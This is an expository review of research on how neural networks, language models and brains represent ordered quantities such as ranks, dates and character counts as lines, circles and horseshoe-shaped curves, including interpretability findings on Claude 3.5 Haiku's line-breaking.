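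Step-by-step reasoning has its own limits. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained one-layer transformers on separate chains of symbols. The networks had to decide whether one symbol led to another, and the test pairs were further apart than any in training. As the number of chains B grew, the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly as 1/B², while networks that first listed the whole chain stayed accurate. Direct answers worked better for long chains, because the longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of its width when it listed the chain. In this task, however, the wrong pairs always came from different chains, so the network had to recognise which symbols belonged together, and a single score per item would not have been enough.

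### One exception to the order

Scores cannot represent a loop in which D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, because no three numbers satisfy all three comparisons. Cheng and Lippl studied what happens when an otherwise consistent order contains one such loop. With nine items, A to I, the network learns the eight neighbouring pairs and one exception, that F beats D. Ideally, it should memorise the loop and still infer that A beats C and C beats G.

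Their theory again assumes fixed hidden features with a conjunctivity factor α (0 for purely additive features, 1 for a lookup table), and the output for an untrained pair is still r_j − r_k. For a trained pair with the correct answer y (+1 or −1), it is

m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), with m = α/(α + 1/c)

where a larger c means a weaker penalty on the weights. The network thus mixes memory and scores, and m is the weight on memory. As the penalty approaches zero, m approaches 1 and the network reproduces all its training answers, including the exception. Minimising the cost of scores and memory under these conditions gives:

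| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

For intermediate α, the scores are reversed inside the loop, with F above E and E above D, because D loses two of its three training comparisons (to C and F), while F wins two of its three (against D and G). Cheng and Lippl explain the reversal as a compromise between minimizing two terms, one for memory and one for the scores. The memory term is smallest when D, E and F all have the same score. The score term is smallest when the scores of A to D and those of F to I are each centred on zero, which puts D well below F.

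The reversal also pulls C down and G up. In the nine-item task with a negligible penalty, C and G have the same score when α is 1/3, and the network wrongly places G above C when α is higher. Without the exception, the same kind of network orders every pair correctly for any α below 1. Adding one ordered item at each end lowers this limit on α from 0.33 to about 0.17, slightly above the 0.15 of a typical ReLU network. Adding two items to the loop instead lowers it only to about 0.31.

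A preference for small weights helps networks find a consistent order, but it can cause systematic errors when the order has an exception. A stronger penalty on the weights reduces m, so the backward scores have more influence on the trained pairs. The errors begin with D–E and E–F, the two ordinary pairs in the loop. The network still gets the exception right because F already scores above D. A stronger penalty can also push C below G.

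Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions by finetuning their language models on orders with an exception. The models usually ordered pairs within A–C and within G–I correctly. They were much less reliable on comparisons between the two groups, and some were wrong more often than right. When the researchers trained only the last layer and strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell faster on D–E and E–F than on the exception, and the models eventually placed G above C. Adding ordered items also hurt performance more than lengthening the loop did, as the theory predicts.

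Loops like this occur in practice. In Texas Hold'em poker, for example, one starting hand can be favored over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. A model can then have a useful overall order and still need information that positions on a single line can't represent.

### Comparing items across a delay

Even when the items have a fully consistent order, not all networks arrange them along a line. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, to choose the higher-ranking of two items. Each of the seven items was a random vector with 100 coordinates, and the networks received the two items one after the other, with a short delay between them.

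Both items enter through the same weights, so without further processing a network would add their scores when it needs to subtract them. Some networks solved this by rotating their activity by half a turn during the delay. If the first item puts the activity at position s₁ on a line, half a turn moves it to −s₁. The second item then adds s₂, and the sign of the result, s₂ − s₁, gives the answer.

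This subtractive solution was typical of networks that could adjust all their weights and were trained with strong penalties on weights and activity. Kay and colleagues also trained networks with fixed, random input weights, which cannot place the items on a line when the items first arrive. To measure how closely the activity for the seven possible first items followed a straight line, they used a collinearity index, which is about 0.28 for random vectors and 1 for a perfect line. The measurements include only networks that ordered every untrained pair correctly.

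| Trainable weights | Penalties | Generalised fully (of 200) | Collinearity, start of delay | Collinearity, end of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strongest | 200 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| All | None | 162 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Recurrent only | Strongest | 200 | about 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Recurrent only | None | 65 | about 0.29 | 0.39 |

Networks can therefore generalise perfectly without a clear line. In some networks the items formed a V instead, with the order folded in the middle. But the networks with the strongest penalties generalised most reliably and had the straightest arrangements by the end of the delay, whether or not they could adjust their input weights. These networks also began training with weaker connections than those without penalties, so the penalties may not fully explain the difference.

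To find out which networks resemble people, Kay and colleagues measured how quickly the networks responded to pairs with an end item. Networks with the subtractive solution were faster when the end item came second, because when it came first, its effect on their activity shrank during the delay. The other three types in the table were usually faster when the end item came first.

The researchers then gave the task to 392 people online and analysed the 292 who did better than chance on the trained pairs at the end of training. Of these, 189 were faster on average when the end item came first and 103 when it came second. The difference was statistically significant for 48 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second.

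These results count against the strongly penalised networks with trainable input weights as a model of how people do the task, but they don't rule out an internal line. The strongly penalised networks with fixed input weights also formed a fairly straight arrangement by the end of the delay, and they responded faster when the end item came first, as most people did. The human pattern may also have a simpler explanation, since anyone who has noticed that A always wins can choose an answer before the second picture appears.

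## Why ordered words form curves: co-occurrence in text

The networks in the last three sections trained on labels that carried information about an order, either a number to predict or the higher-ranking item in a pair. Language models train on text, mostly by predicting the next word, and no label specifies that 1911 comes before 1912. But their vectors for years and months often lie in order too. The best-supported explanation is that words for nearby dates appear in similar contexts, which also explains why the ordered vectors usually form a curve.

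### Horseshoes in voting records

Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists noticed decades ago that items with a single underlying order often form a horseshoe when plotted on their first two components. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, explained the shape using votes in the US House of Representatives. For each pair of 401 members, they calculated the share d of 669 roll calls in 2005 on which the two disagreed, and used 1 − e⁻ᵈ as the dissimilarity. They chose this measure, which levels off as d grows, because they trusted small differences more than large ones.

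They then applied multidimensional scaling, which positions points so that their distances approximate a table of dissimilarities. It centres the table and takes the leading eigenvectors, and for Euclidean distances it gives the same positions as PCA. The result was two horseshoes, one for each party. The first component (eigenvalue 0.132) separated Democrats from Republicans, and the second and third (0.0076 and 0.0063) arranged the members within each party. The order mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal the members were. But two Republicans with the same rating ended up 125 places apart, because they never both took the liberal side on any of the 20 rated votes.

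If the dissimilarity between words levels off as they get further apart in an order, the two ends of the order are hardly further from each other than from the middle. Points on a straight line can't have these distances, so the words lie on a curve.

In the paper's simple model of voting, the records would bend even without the levelling off. Members stand on a line from left to right, and each bill has a random cut-point that divides the yes votes from the no votes. Suppose there are five members, with one cut-point between each pair of neighbours. Neighbours disagree on one vote, and the members at the two ends disagree on all four. If a yes counts as ½ and a no as −½, the distance between two voting records is the square root of the number of disagreements. Neighbours are therefore 1 apart, but the ends are only 2 apart instead of the 4 they would be on a straight line, because each bill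 moves the record in a new direction, as in a random walk.

### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues apply similar mathematics to text. They start with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from which words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i be the overall frequency of word i. The normalised co-occurrence is

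M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

This quantity is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times that often. It stays close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij / P_i P_j).

Earlier work by two of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately finds the vectors whose inner products w_i · w_j best match M_ij. If the vectors have d dimensions, the best match uses the d leading eigenvectors of M. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's magnitude. If d is large enough for the inner products to match M exactly, PCA on the vectors for a set of words, such as the months, gives the eigenvectors of the block of M for those words, after that block is centred.

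The theory needs one further assumption, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The co-occurrence of two words in the set depends only on the distance between them:

M_ij = C(|x_i − x_j|)

Here x_i is the word's position in time and C is the kernel. For example, January and March should have the same normalised co-occurrence as June and August, which are also two months apart. In counts from English Wikipedia, both months and years approximately follow this pattern, and C falls roughly exponentially with distance.

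### Circles for months, open curves for years

The months repeat, so every month has the same pattern of neighbours. Take a wave cos(kx) that fits into the year a whole number of times, and multiply it by the table of co-occurrences. The entry for the month at position x becomes

Σ C(a) cos(k(x + a)) = cos(kx) · Σ C(a) cos(ka)

where a runs over the intervals from that month to all the months. The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions. Multiplication by the table only rescales the wave, which makes it an eigenvector. The wave sin(kx) is another, with the same eigenvalue. If slower waves have larger eigenvalues, as they do for an exponential kernel, the first two components are the sine and cosine of a once-a-year wave. Together they trace a circle.

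The first two components trace a circle, completing one cycle a year. The next two complete two cycles, the two after that complete three, and so on. For twelve months and an exponential kernel, the formulas give the first pair at most about 63 per cent of the variance. The second pair bends the loop out of its plane into a saddle. This fits what Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B, where the loops for months and weekdays look like circles in two components but move back and forth along a third.

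Years don't repeat. A year near the end of the range has neighbours on only one side, so the argument for the months fails. For the exponential kernel e^(−|x−y|/σ) on the interval from −1 to 1, however, Karkada and colleagues found an exact solution in the limit of many closely spaced items. An eigenvector φ of the centred table satisfies

∫ e^(−|x−y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x) + constant

Applying the operator 1 − σ²·d²/dx² to both sides turns the kernel into a spike at y = x, so the integral reduces to 2σφ(x). What remains is φ″ = −k²φ + constant, the equation of a wave, with

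λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

The conditions at the two ends allow only certain wavenumbers k:

- For odd n, component n is proportional to sin(k_n x), with tan k_n = −σk_n.
- For even n, it is proportional to cos(k_n x) − sin(k_n)/k_n, with tan k_n = k_n/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k_n²).

Each component's variance is its λ, and its amplitude is the square root of that λ. Diaconis and colleagues solved the same equation in 2008 for what amounts to σ = 2. The first two components form a horseshoe when plotted against each other, as they do for a random walk.

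### How much variance the first component holds

Neither paper gives the share of variance on each component, but the shares follow from the published formulas. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal of the centred table, which for σ = 1 is 1 − e⁻², or 0.865. This gives:

| Component | Wavenumber | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.391 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.29 | 0.170 | 20% |
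| 3 | 4.91 | 0.080 | 9% |
| 4 | 6.36 | 0.048 | 6% |

The remaining fifth is spread over waves of increasing frequency. So the words are perfectly ordered along the curve, but less than half of their variance lies along any one direction.

The first component doesn't preserve the order perfectly either. The wave sin(2.03x) peaks at x = 0.77 and then falls. If the interval represented the years 1900 to 2000, the first component would rise until about 1989 and then fall, giving 2000 the same value as 1977. Rank alignment is still about 0.98, so a high correlation doesn't rule out folding at the ends of an order. Diaconis and colleagues observed the same folding in data on Congress, where the most extreme members were slightly inside the tips of the horseshoes.

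A wider kernel, in which co-occurrence fades more slowly, straightens the curve only up to a point. As σ grows without limit, the wavenumbers approach nπ/2 and the first share approaches 6/π², or 61 per cent, the same as for a random walk. A Gaussian kernel, e^(−(x−y)²/σ²), behaves quite differently:

| Width σ | First share, exponential kernel | First share, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 74% |
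| 2 | 52% | 91% |
| 5 | 57% | 98% |
| Without limit | 61% | 100% |

These figures are also calculations, not measurements. A short expansion explains them. For large σ, the Gaussian kernel is approximately

1 − (x − y)²/σ² = 1 − x²/σ² − y²/σ² + 2xy/σ²

Centring removes every term that depends on x alone or on y alone. Only 2xy/σ² remains, which is the inner product of points at positions √2·x/σ and √2·y/σ on a straight line. The exponential kernel is approximately 1 − |x − y|/σ, which centring does not reduce to a single product.

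Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022) give the general result in *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*. When ε = 1/σ is small, the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel scale as 1, ε², ε⁴ and so on, while those of an exponential kernel scale as 1, ε, ε, ε. The first eigenvector is constant in the limit, so centring removes it. The next eigenvalue of the Gaussian kernel then dominates the rest, whereas the remaining eigenvalues of the exponential kernel all shrink at the same rate, so none comes to dominate.

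Whether the vectors form a line or a curve therefore depends on the top of the kernel. The squared distance between two vectors is 2(C(0) − C(Δ)), where Δ is the gap between their items. If the peak is sharp, the squared distance is proportional to Δ, so distance grows as √Δ, as in a random walk. If the peak is rounded, the squared distance is proportional to Δ², so distance grows as Δ, as on a line. Words would lie close to a line if the peak were rounded and also wide compared with their whole range.

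The two main theories of these curves disagree about whether cosine similarity has a rounded or a sharp peak where two values coincide. Modell and colleagues assume that similarity is a smooth function of the squared distance between the values, which gives a rounded peak. They prove that length along the curve is then proportional to the length of time it represents, and they present plots for colours, years and dates as evidence for this assumption. Karkada and colleagues fit an exponential kernel, which has a sharp peak, to word counts. With such a kernel, the curve would grow longer without limit as the items became more closely spaced. A direct test would divide the distance between vectors for years two apart by the distance for years one apart. If the kernel is much wider than a year, the ratio should be near 2 for a rounded peak and near 1.4 for a sharp one.

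The shares are also rough because the exponential fits the Wikipedia counts for months well except on the diagonal of the table, which holds each word's co-occurrence with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that changing every diagonal entry by a constant does not reorder the components. But it adds the same amount to each component's variance, so it changes their shares.

### Tests on real vectors

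Karkada and colleagues built their table from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated the kernel from the counts and compared the predicted shapes with actual word vectors and with the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The months formed a loop and the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, much as predicted. Plots of one component of the year vectors against another showed the looping figures that two waves of different frequency should produce. The plots also had small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years, which breaks the symmetry that the theory assumes.

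A second prediction is that, with r components of a repeating sequence, the best linear probe for position should miss at most about 12/(π²(r − 1)) of the variance, so 13 components are enough to explain 90 per cent. Each faster wave adds finer detail, so the ripples in the curve help a probe read exact values. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 of them. They report that the training error fell at the predicted rate. At 60 components the probe could fit its training years exactly, but the error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large probe weights removed this peak.

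The theorem's proof assumes that the sequence wraps around, so position jumps from the last item back to the first, and it takes many waves to approximate that jump closely. An open sequence has no such jump, so it needs fewer waves. If the sequence in the σ = 1 example were open, the first component alone would explain 95 per cent of the variance in position, and the first three together would explain 99 per cent.

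The same reasoning extends to places. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them. The leading components should then vary slowly across the country, as they do in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines what information in static word vectors lets a probe predict coordinates. The similarity of a place's name to many ordinary words correlates with the place's coordinates, with correlations of up to 0.45. Removing the directions of country names worsened the probe's predictions more than removing those of random words. An accurate map in a language model could therefore come from the contexts of place names alone.

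*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the idea to a tree of concepts instead of a sequence. It replaces distance in time with distance on the tree and finds that average co-occurrence also decays quickly with that distance.

### The circle survives without its own data

Karkada and colleagues also removed the data that seemed to produce the circle. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, so the months' block of M contained only zeros. Surprisingly, with vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot's axes leave out May, whose static vector also reflects its use as a verb.) The inner products between the months were also close to the deleted values.

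If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros, and the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they keep only the strongest patterns in the whole table. Seasonal variation is one of those patterns because it affects many words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August".

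Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a favourite season t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is a symmetric function with its peak at 0 and an average of 0. If two words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)·(1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. Co-occurrence depends only on the difference between the two seasons, so translation symmetry no longer has to be an assumption. The large eigenvalues of this table grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months is a change of fixed size, so with enough seasonal words it barely moves the leading eigenvectors.

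Further experiments support this account. A table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without month–month co-occurrences, was enough to recover the circle. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, which have no season, did not recover the order of the months. The error in the recovered shape fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

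If g is smooth, the hidden-variable model does not exactly match the exponential kernel, because K has a rounded peak and an exponential has a sharp one. Monthly data cannot distinguish the two, because the rounding could occur over intervals shorter than a month.

The experiment also shows that the vectors for February and March can be neighbours when the model has never read that March follows February, or even seen the two words together. An observer therefore can't infer from an ordered curve that the model encountered the order in its training text.

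### Context, and the gaps between words

The proofs apply to word-embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence. They also assume that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, although about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. The argument holds under a weaker assumption, but the fitted kernel then predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes. Nobody has derived these shapes from the training of a transformer, so the evidence for language models is only that the shapes look alike.

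Language models also change a word's vector according to its context. When Gemma 2 2B receives "May" on its own, the word's vector stays out of place relative to the other months in every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector moves into its place among the other months, and the circle they form becomes rounder from layer to layer. Other distortions come from how a model splits its input. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors, which no theory based on distance in time would predict.

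In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated the average attention from one word to another in each attention head. They used these averages in place of real attention to predict how the mean vectors of 1,000 common tokens change through the layers. In GPT-2, the cosine between predicted and true vectors, after centring, was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. Word co-occurrence gave worse predictions than measured attention, but better ones than the other substitutes they tried. Early in training, replacing every head with its average left the loss of three Pythia models unchanged. Simple corpus statistics thus seem to account for most of what attention does early in training, and less of it later.

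The prompt can determine whether a shape is visible. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven large models the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". In six of the models, a linear fit to the eight leading components placed held-out objects on a sphere that matched the night sky, with a best R² of 0.65 to 0.85. With general prompts about an object's age or discovery, the same components contained almost no trace of the sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how well co-occurrence explains the sphere.

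Co-occurrence fixes only the positions of words that exist, so the curve between them is interpolation. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested whether time of day fills the gaps between weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. In prompts that combined a clock time with a day, 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Shifts within the plane were at most 6.3 degrees, about the same as those produced by an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the vectors formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Different contexts moved all seven clusters together but did not rotate them around the ring.

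## Why one quantity is often spread over several dimensions

The statistics of text can bend the representations of ordered words into a curve, whether or not the curve is useful. Another explanation is that the curve helps the network produce its output. One number per item is enough to compare two values, but naming an exact value is much harder when the values lie on a straight line.

### Comparing and naming

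To name a value, the last layer of a language model gives every possible token k a score

z_k = u_k·h + b_k

where h is the final vector, u_k is the token's own weight vector, and b_k is a constant called a bias. The token with the highest score wins.

Suppose there are no biases and the values lie on a line through the origin, so that a value at position s has the representation h = s·w. The score of token k is then s times a fixed number, u_k·w. The token with the largest such number scores highest when s is positive, and the token with the smallest scores highest when s is negative. So only two tokens can ever score highest, however many the model has.

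A line that misses the origin solves this problem. Let h = s·w + c, where w and c have length 1 and are perpendicular. With the weights u_k = k·w − (k²/2)·c, the scores are

z_k = k·s − k²/2 = s²/2 − (s − k)²/2

The term s²/2 is the same for every token, so the token whose value is closest to s gets the highest score. A straight line is therefore enough to distinguish any number of values, but the scores become very uneven.

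For the values 1 to 10, when s = 10, token 10 scores 50, token 9 scores 49.5 and token 1 scores 9.5. When s = 1, token 1 scores 0.5, token 2 scores 0 and token 10 scores −40. The correct token always scores 0.5 more than its neighbours, but it can score 40.5 more than the token at the far end of the range, a gap 81 times as large. When the model converts scores into probabilities, a gap of 0.5 gives a correct token in the middle of the range a probability of only about 40 per cent. To raise this to 99 per cent, the model would have to multiply all the scores by about 10.6, which would take the highest to about 530. With 150 values, the largest gap would be more than 22,000 times the smallest.

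No other choice of positions and weights on a straight line avoids this growth. Let a_k be the slope of token k's score along the line, and require each value to beat its neighbours by at least m. Between the positions s_k and s_{k+1}, the lead of token k + 1 over token k has to rise from −m or less to m or more, so

(a_{k+1} − a_k)(s_{k+1} − s_k) ≥ 2m

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives (a_N − a_1)(s_N − s_1) ≥ 2m(N − 1)². The left side equals the lead of token N over token 1 at the top of the range plus the lead of token 1 over token N at the bottom, so at least one of these leads is m(N − 1)² or more. For ten values and m = 0.5, this bound is the 40.5 found above.

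Bending the line reduces the imbalance. If every value has a vector of length 1 and its token's weights are that same vector, each lead is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The table starts with a circle and then adds waves of equal size at two and three times its frequency.

| Arrangement of ten values | Span dimension | Largest lead divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, offset from the origin | 1 | 81 |
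| Circle | 2 | 10.5 |
| Circle and a wave twice as fast | 4 | 3.5 |
| The same and a wave three times as fast | 6 | 2.0 |
| All values equally far apart | 9 | 1 |

A few extra dimensions bring most of the benefit, but they also make some distant values more alike than closer ones. In the four-dimensional arrangement, the cosines for values one to five steps apart are 0.56, −0.25, −0.56, −0.25 and 0, so similarity falls until three steps and then rises.

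This argument applies only where a linear map reads the representation. Hidden units with thresholds can pick out single values along a straight line, so a network could store a quantity on a line and bend that line in a later layer.

### The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues made the most detailed study of such a curve in a language model. Their work, first published in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their character counts. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width limit from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word still fits. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

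Although a linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), the representations of the counts do not lie on a line. When the researchers averaged the activity after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they needed six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The averages look like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

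The researchers also trained 150 classifying probes, one for each count, which had a typical error of five characters. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² would imply about the same error. These figures are therefore no evidence that the extra dimensions make a single token's count easier to read.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of the curve using a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of ten million. Ten features varied with the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and two or three were active at a time. Adding up the ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features.

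The ranges grew wider as the count increased, so the features distinguish large counts less finely than small ones. People and animals perceive numbers in a similar way. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with nearly the same ranges, so the ranges are less likely to be an accident of one dictionary.

### Ringing

Each classifying probe responded most strongly at its own count. Its response fell at nearby counts, then rose again at more distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing, and explain it with two simplified models.

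The first explanation begins with an ideal table of similarities, in which each value resembles its neighbours and is orthogonal to all the others. Such a table needs about as many dimensions as there are values. The best approximation in fewer dimensions, by squared error, keeps only the leading eigenvectors. If the values form a circle, these eigenvectors are waves, and the approximation usually keeps the slow ones and drops the fast ones. A few slow waves can't form a narrow peak without ripples on either side, as in the ten-value example in four dimensions.

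The second is a physical simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their table of inner products shows two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions produces more bends. In three dimensions, the points can form a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the shapes that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

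Both models treat the sequence as a loop, although character counts don't form one. The approximation is still fairly good, since pure waves explained at most 10 per cent less variance in the real curve than the same number of principal components. The paper calls rippled representations optimal, but in the first model it proves this only for a pattern of similarity chosen in advance, and neither model includes a task. Word co-occurrence produces the same kind of waves. Ringing therefore shows that a sharply peaked pattern of similarity has been squeezed into a few dimensions, but it doesn't explain why the network has that pattern.

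### Comparing counts by rotation

The way the model uses the curve is better evidence that it has a function. An attention head sets how much the current token draws on an earlier one by applying a linear map to each token's vector and taking the inner product of the results. At each line break, the model uses a second curve to store the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose maps rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

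A circle shows how this works. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the width k at the angle ωk, then rotate the count by ωε. The inner product becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

which peaks when ε characters remain, for every width. On a curve made of several waves, the map has to turn each wave by its own matching angle. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an arbitrary curve with strong bends, such as one from their physical simulation, does not allow a linear map to slide it along itself. A curve built from waves does, and so, approximately, does the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is a reason to think that the shape suits the computation, beyond merely fitting into a small space.

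They also argue that one dimension would not be enough for the comparison, because a head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product has no natural threshold. That is true of lines through the origin. But if each vector also has a constant component, a head could take the inner product of (i, 1) and (1, ε − k), where i is the count and k is the width. The result, i − k + ε, crosses zero when ε characters remain. This is enough to detect the end of the line, so a curve is not the only way to make the comparison. For a given width, however, this inner product can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so it can't peak at a particular distance from the end of the line.

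Their argument about resolution is stronger. Once a transformer has normalised its vectors to the same length, even an infinitely long straight line covers at most half a circle. If ten values are spaced one unit apart on a line that passes one unit from the origin, and are centred on the line's closest point to the origin, the middle two end up 53 degrees apart and the last two only 3.4. A curve can keep all the vectors at similar lengths and still separate neighbours throughout the range.

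The model uses several attention heads to build the curve. In the first layer, the output of each main counting head lies almost along a single ray, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The boundary heads also operate in groups, usually of about three heads with different offsets. One of these heads, taken alone, produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The group's combined output follows a curve as the number of remaining characters changes, and two components capture 92 per cent of its variance.

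Near its end, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along curves that bend only moderately. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The straighter arrangement appears where the model has to compare two numbers, as we would expect from the functional argument. But both numbers also have a small range here, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute the straighter arrangement to that.

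### Changing the model's count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the count from the activity of one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then changed the count itself. One prompt stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum", which is too long to fit. If μ_c is the average activity for a count of c, the patched activity is

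a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They applied this change to the last token in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the token before it a count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing activity only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to control whether the model broke the line. A similar patch to the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

These results are good evidence that the model's line breaks depend on position along the curve. They don't show that the model needs all six dimensions, because the patch replaced all six coordinates at once.

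The researchers also disrupted the count by changing the text. Some of the heads that measure line length normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in code diffs they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

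### Lines and horseshoes in the brain

Neuroscientists have found both straight and curved arrangements in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in attention and eye movements. Ganguli, Bisley and colleagues (2008), in *One-dimensional dynamics of attention and decision making in LIP*, found that slowly varying activity followed essentially one dimension in both an attention task and a very different decision task. The slow patterns were proportional to the neurons' spontaneous activity, so the neurons' firing rates rose and fell together and the states lay near a line through the origin.

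Okazawa, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Representational geometry of perceptual decisions in the monkey parietal cortex*, found that population activity in the same area moved along a curve as the evidence for a decision changed. Their monkeys judged either the direction of moving dots or the category of a face, with evidence that ranged from strong support for one answer to strong support for the other. Three components captured 78 per cent of the variance in the motion task and 54 per cent in the face task.

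The curve also lay at a different angle in each task. As a result, stronger evidence for one of the choices raised the average firing rate in the motion task and lowered it in the face task, although responses were ordered by strength of evidence along the curve in both. Averaging over neurons projects their activity onto a single direction, which can reverse or fold an order that is intact along the curve.

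On a horseshoe, position from one end to the other gives the balance of evidence, and position along the axis of symmetry gives the strength of the evidence, whichever choice it favors. A linear readout can therefore recover how easy the decision is, which it could not do if the representation were a straight line. Okazawa and colleagues found no apparent contribution of this signal to the monkeys' confidence, although helping an animal judge its confidence looks like a useful function for the bend.

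The representation of a learned order can also curve. Yang and Maass set out to explain an fMRI experiment in which 34 people learned the order of twelve unfamiliar objects from comparisons, at first as two separate sets of six. In people's parietal and frontal cortex, the objects lay in order along a horseshoe, whereas a small neural network trained on the same comparisons put them on straight lines. The experimenters suggested, among other explanations, that the bend lets a linear readout separate each item from its neighbours, which is the naming argument.

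Yang and Maass propose a different cause. In their model, the score that a neuron acquires through the Rank Learning Rule passes to a second population of neurons with staggered thresholds. Inhibition silences each of these neurons again at higher ranks, so that each one responds to a limited range. Let the ranks correspond to evenly spaced angles θ from 0 to π. If the ranges overlap, the first two principal components of the population's activity are approximately cos θ and cos 2θ. Since

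cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1

the second component is a quadratic function of the first, and the ranks lie on a parabola. The effect already appears with six ranks and eight neurons.

A parabola would also appear without inhibition if the neurons switched on at different ranks and stayed on, because the distances between ranks would then be those of a random walk. A horseshoe is therefore evidence that neurons respond at different points in the ranking, but not that each one prefers a particular rank. The arrangement would look much straighter if most of the variance came from neurons whose firing increases steadily with rank, so Yang and Maass go too far in predicting horseshoes in all two-dimensional projections of a quantity for which tuned neurons exist.

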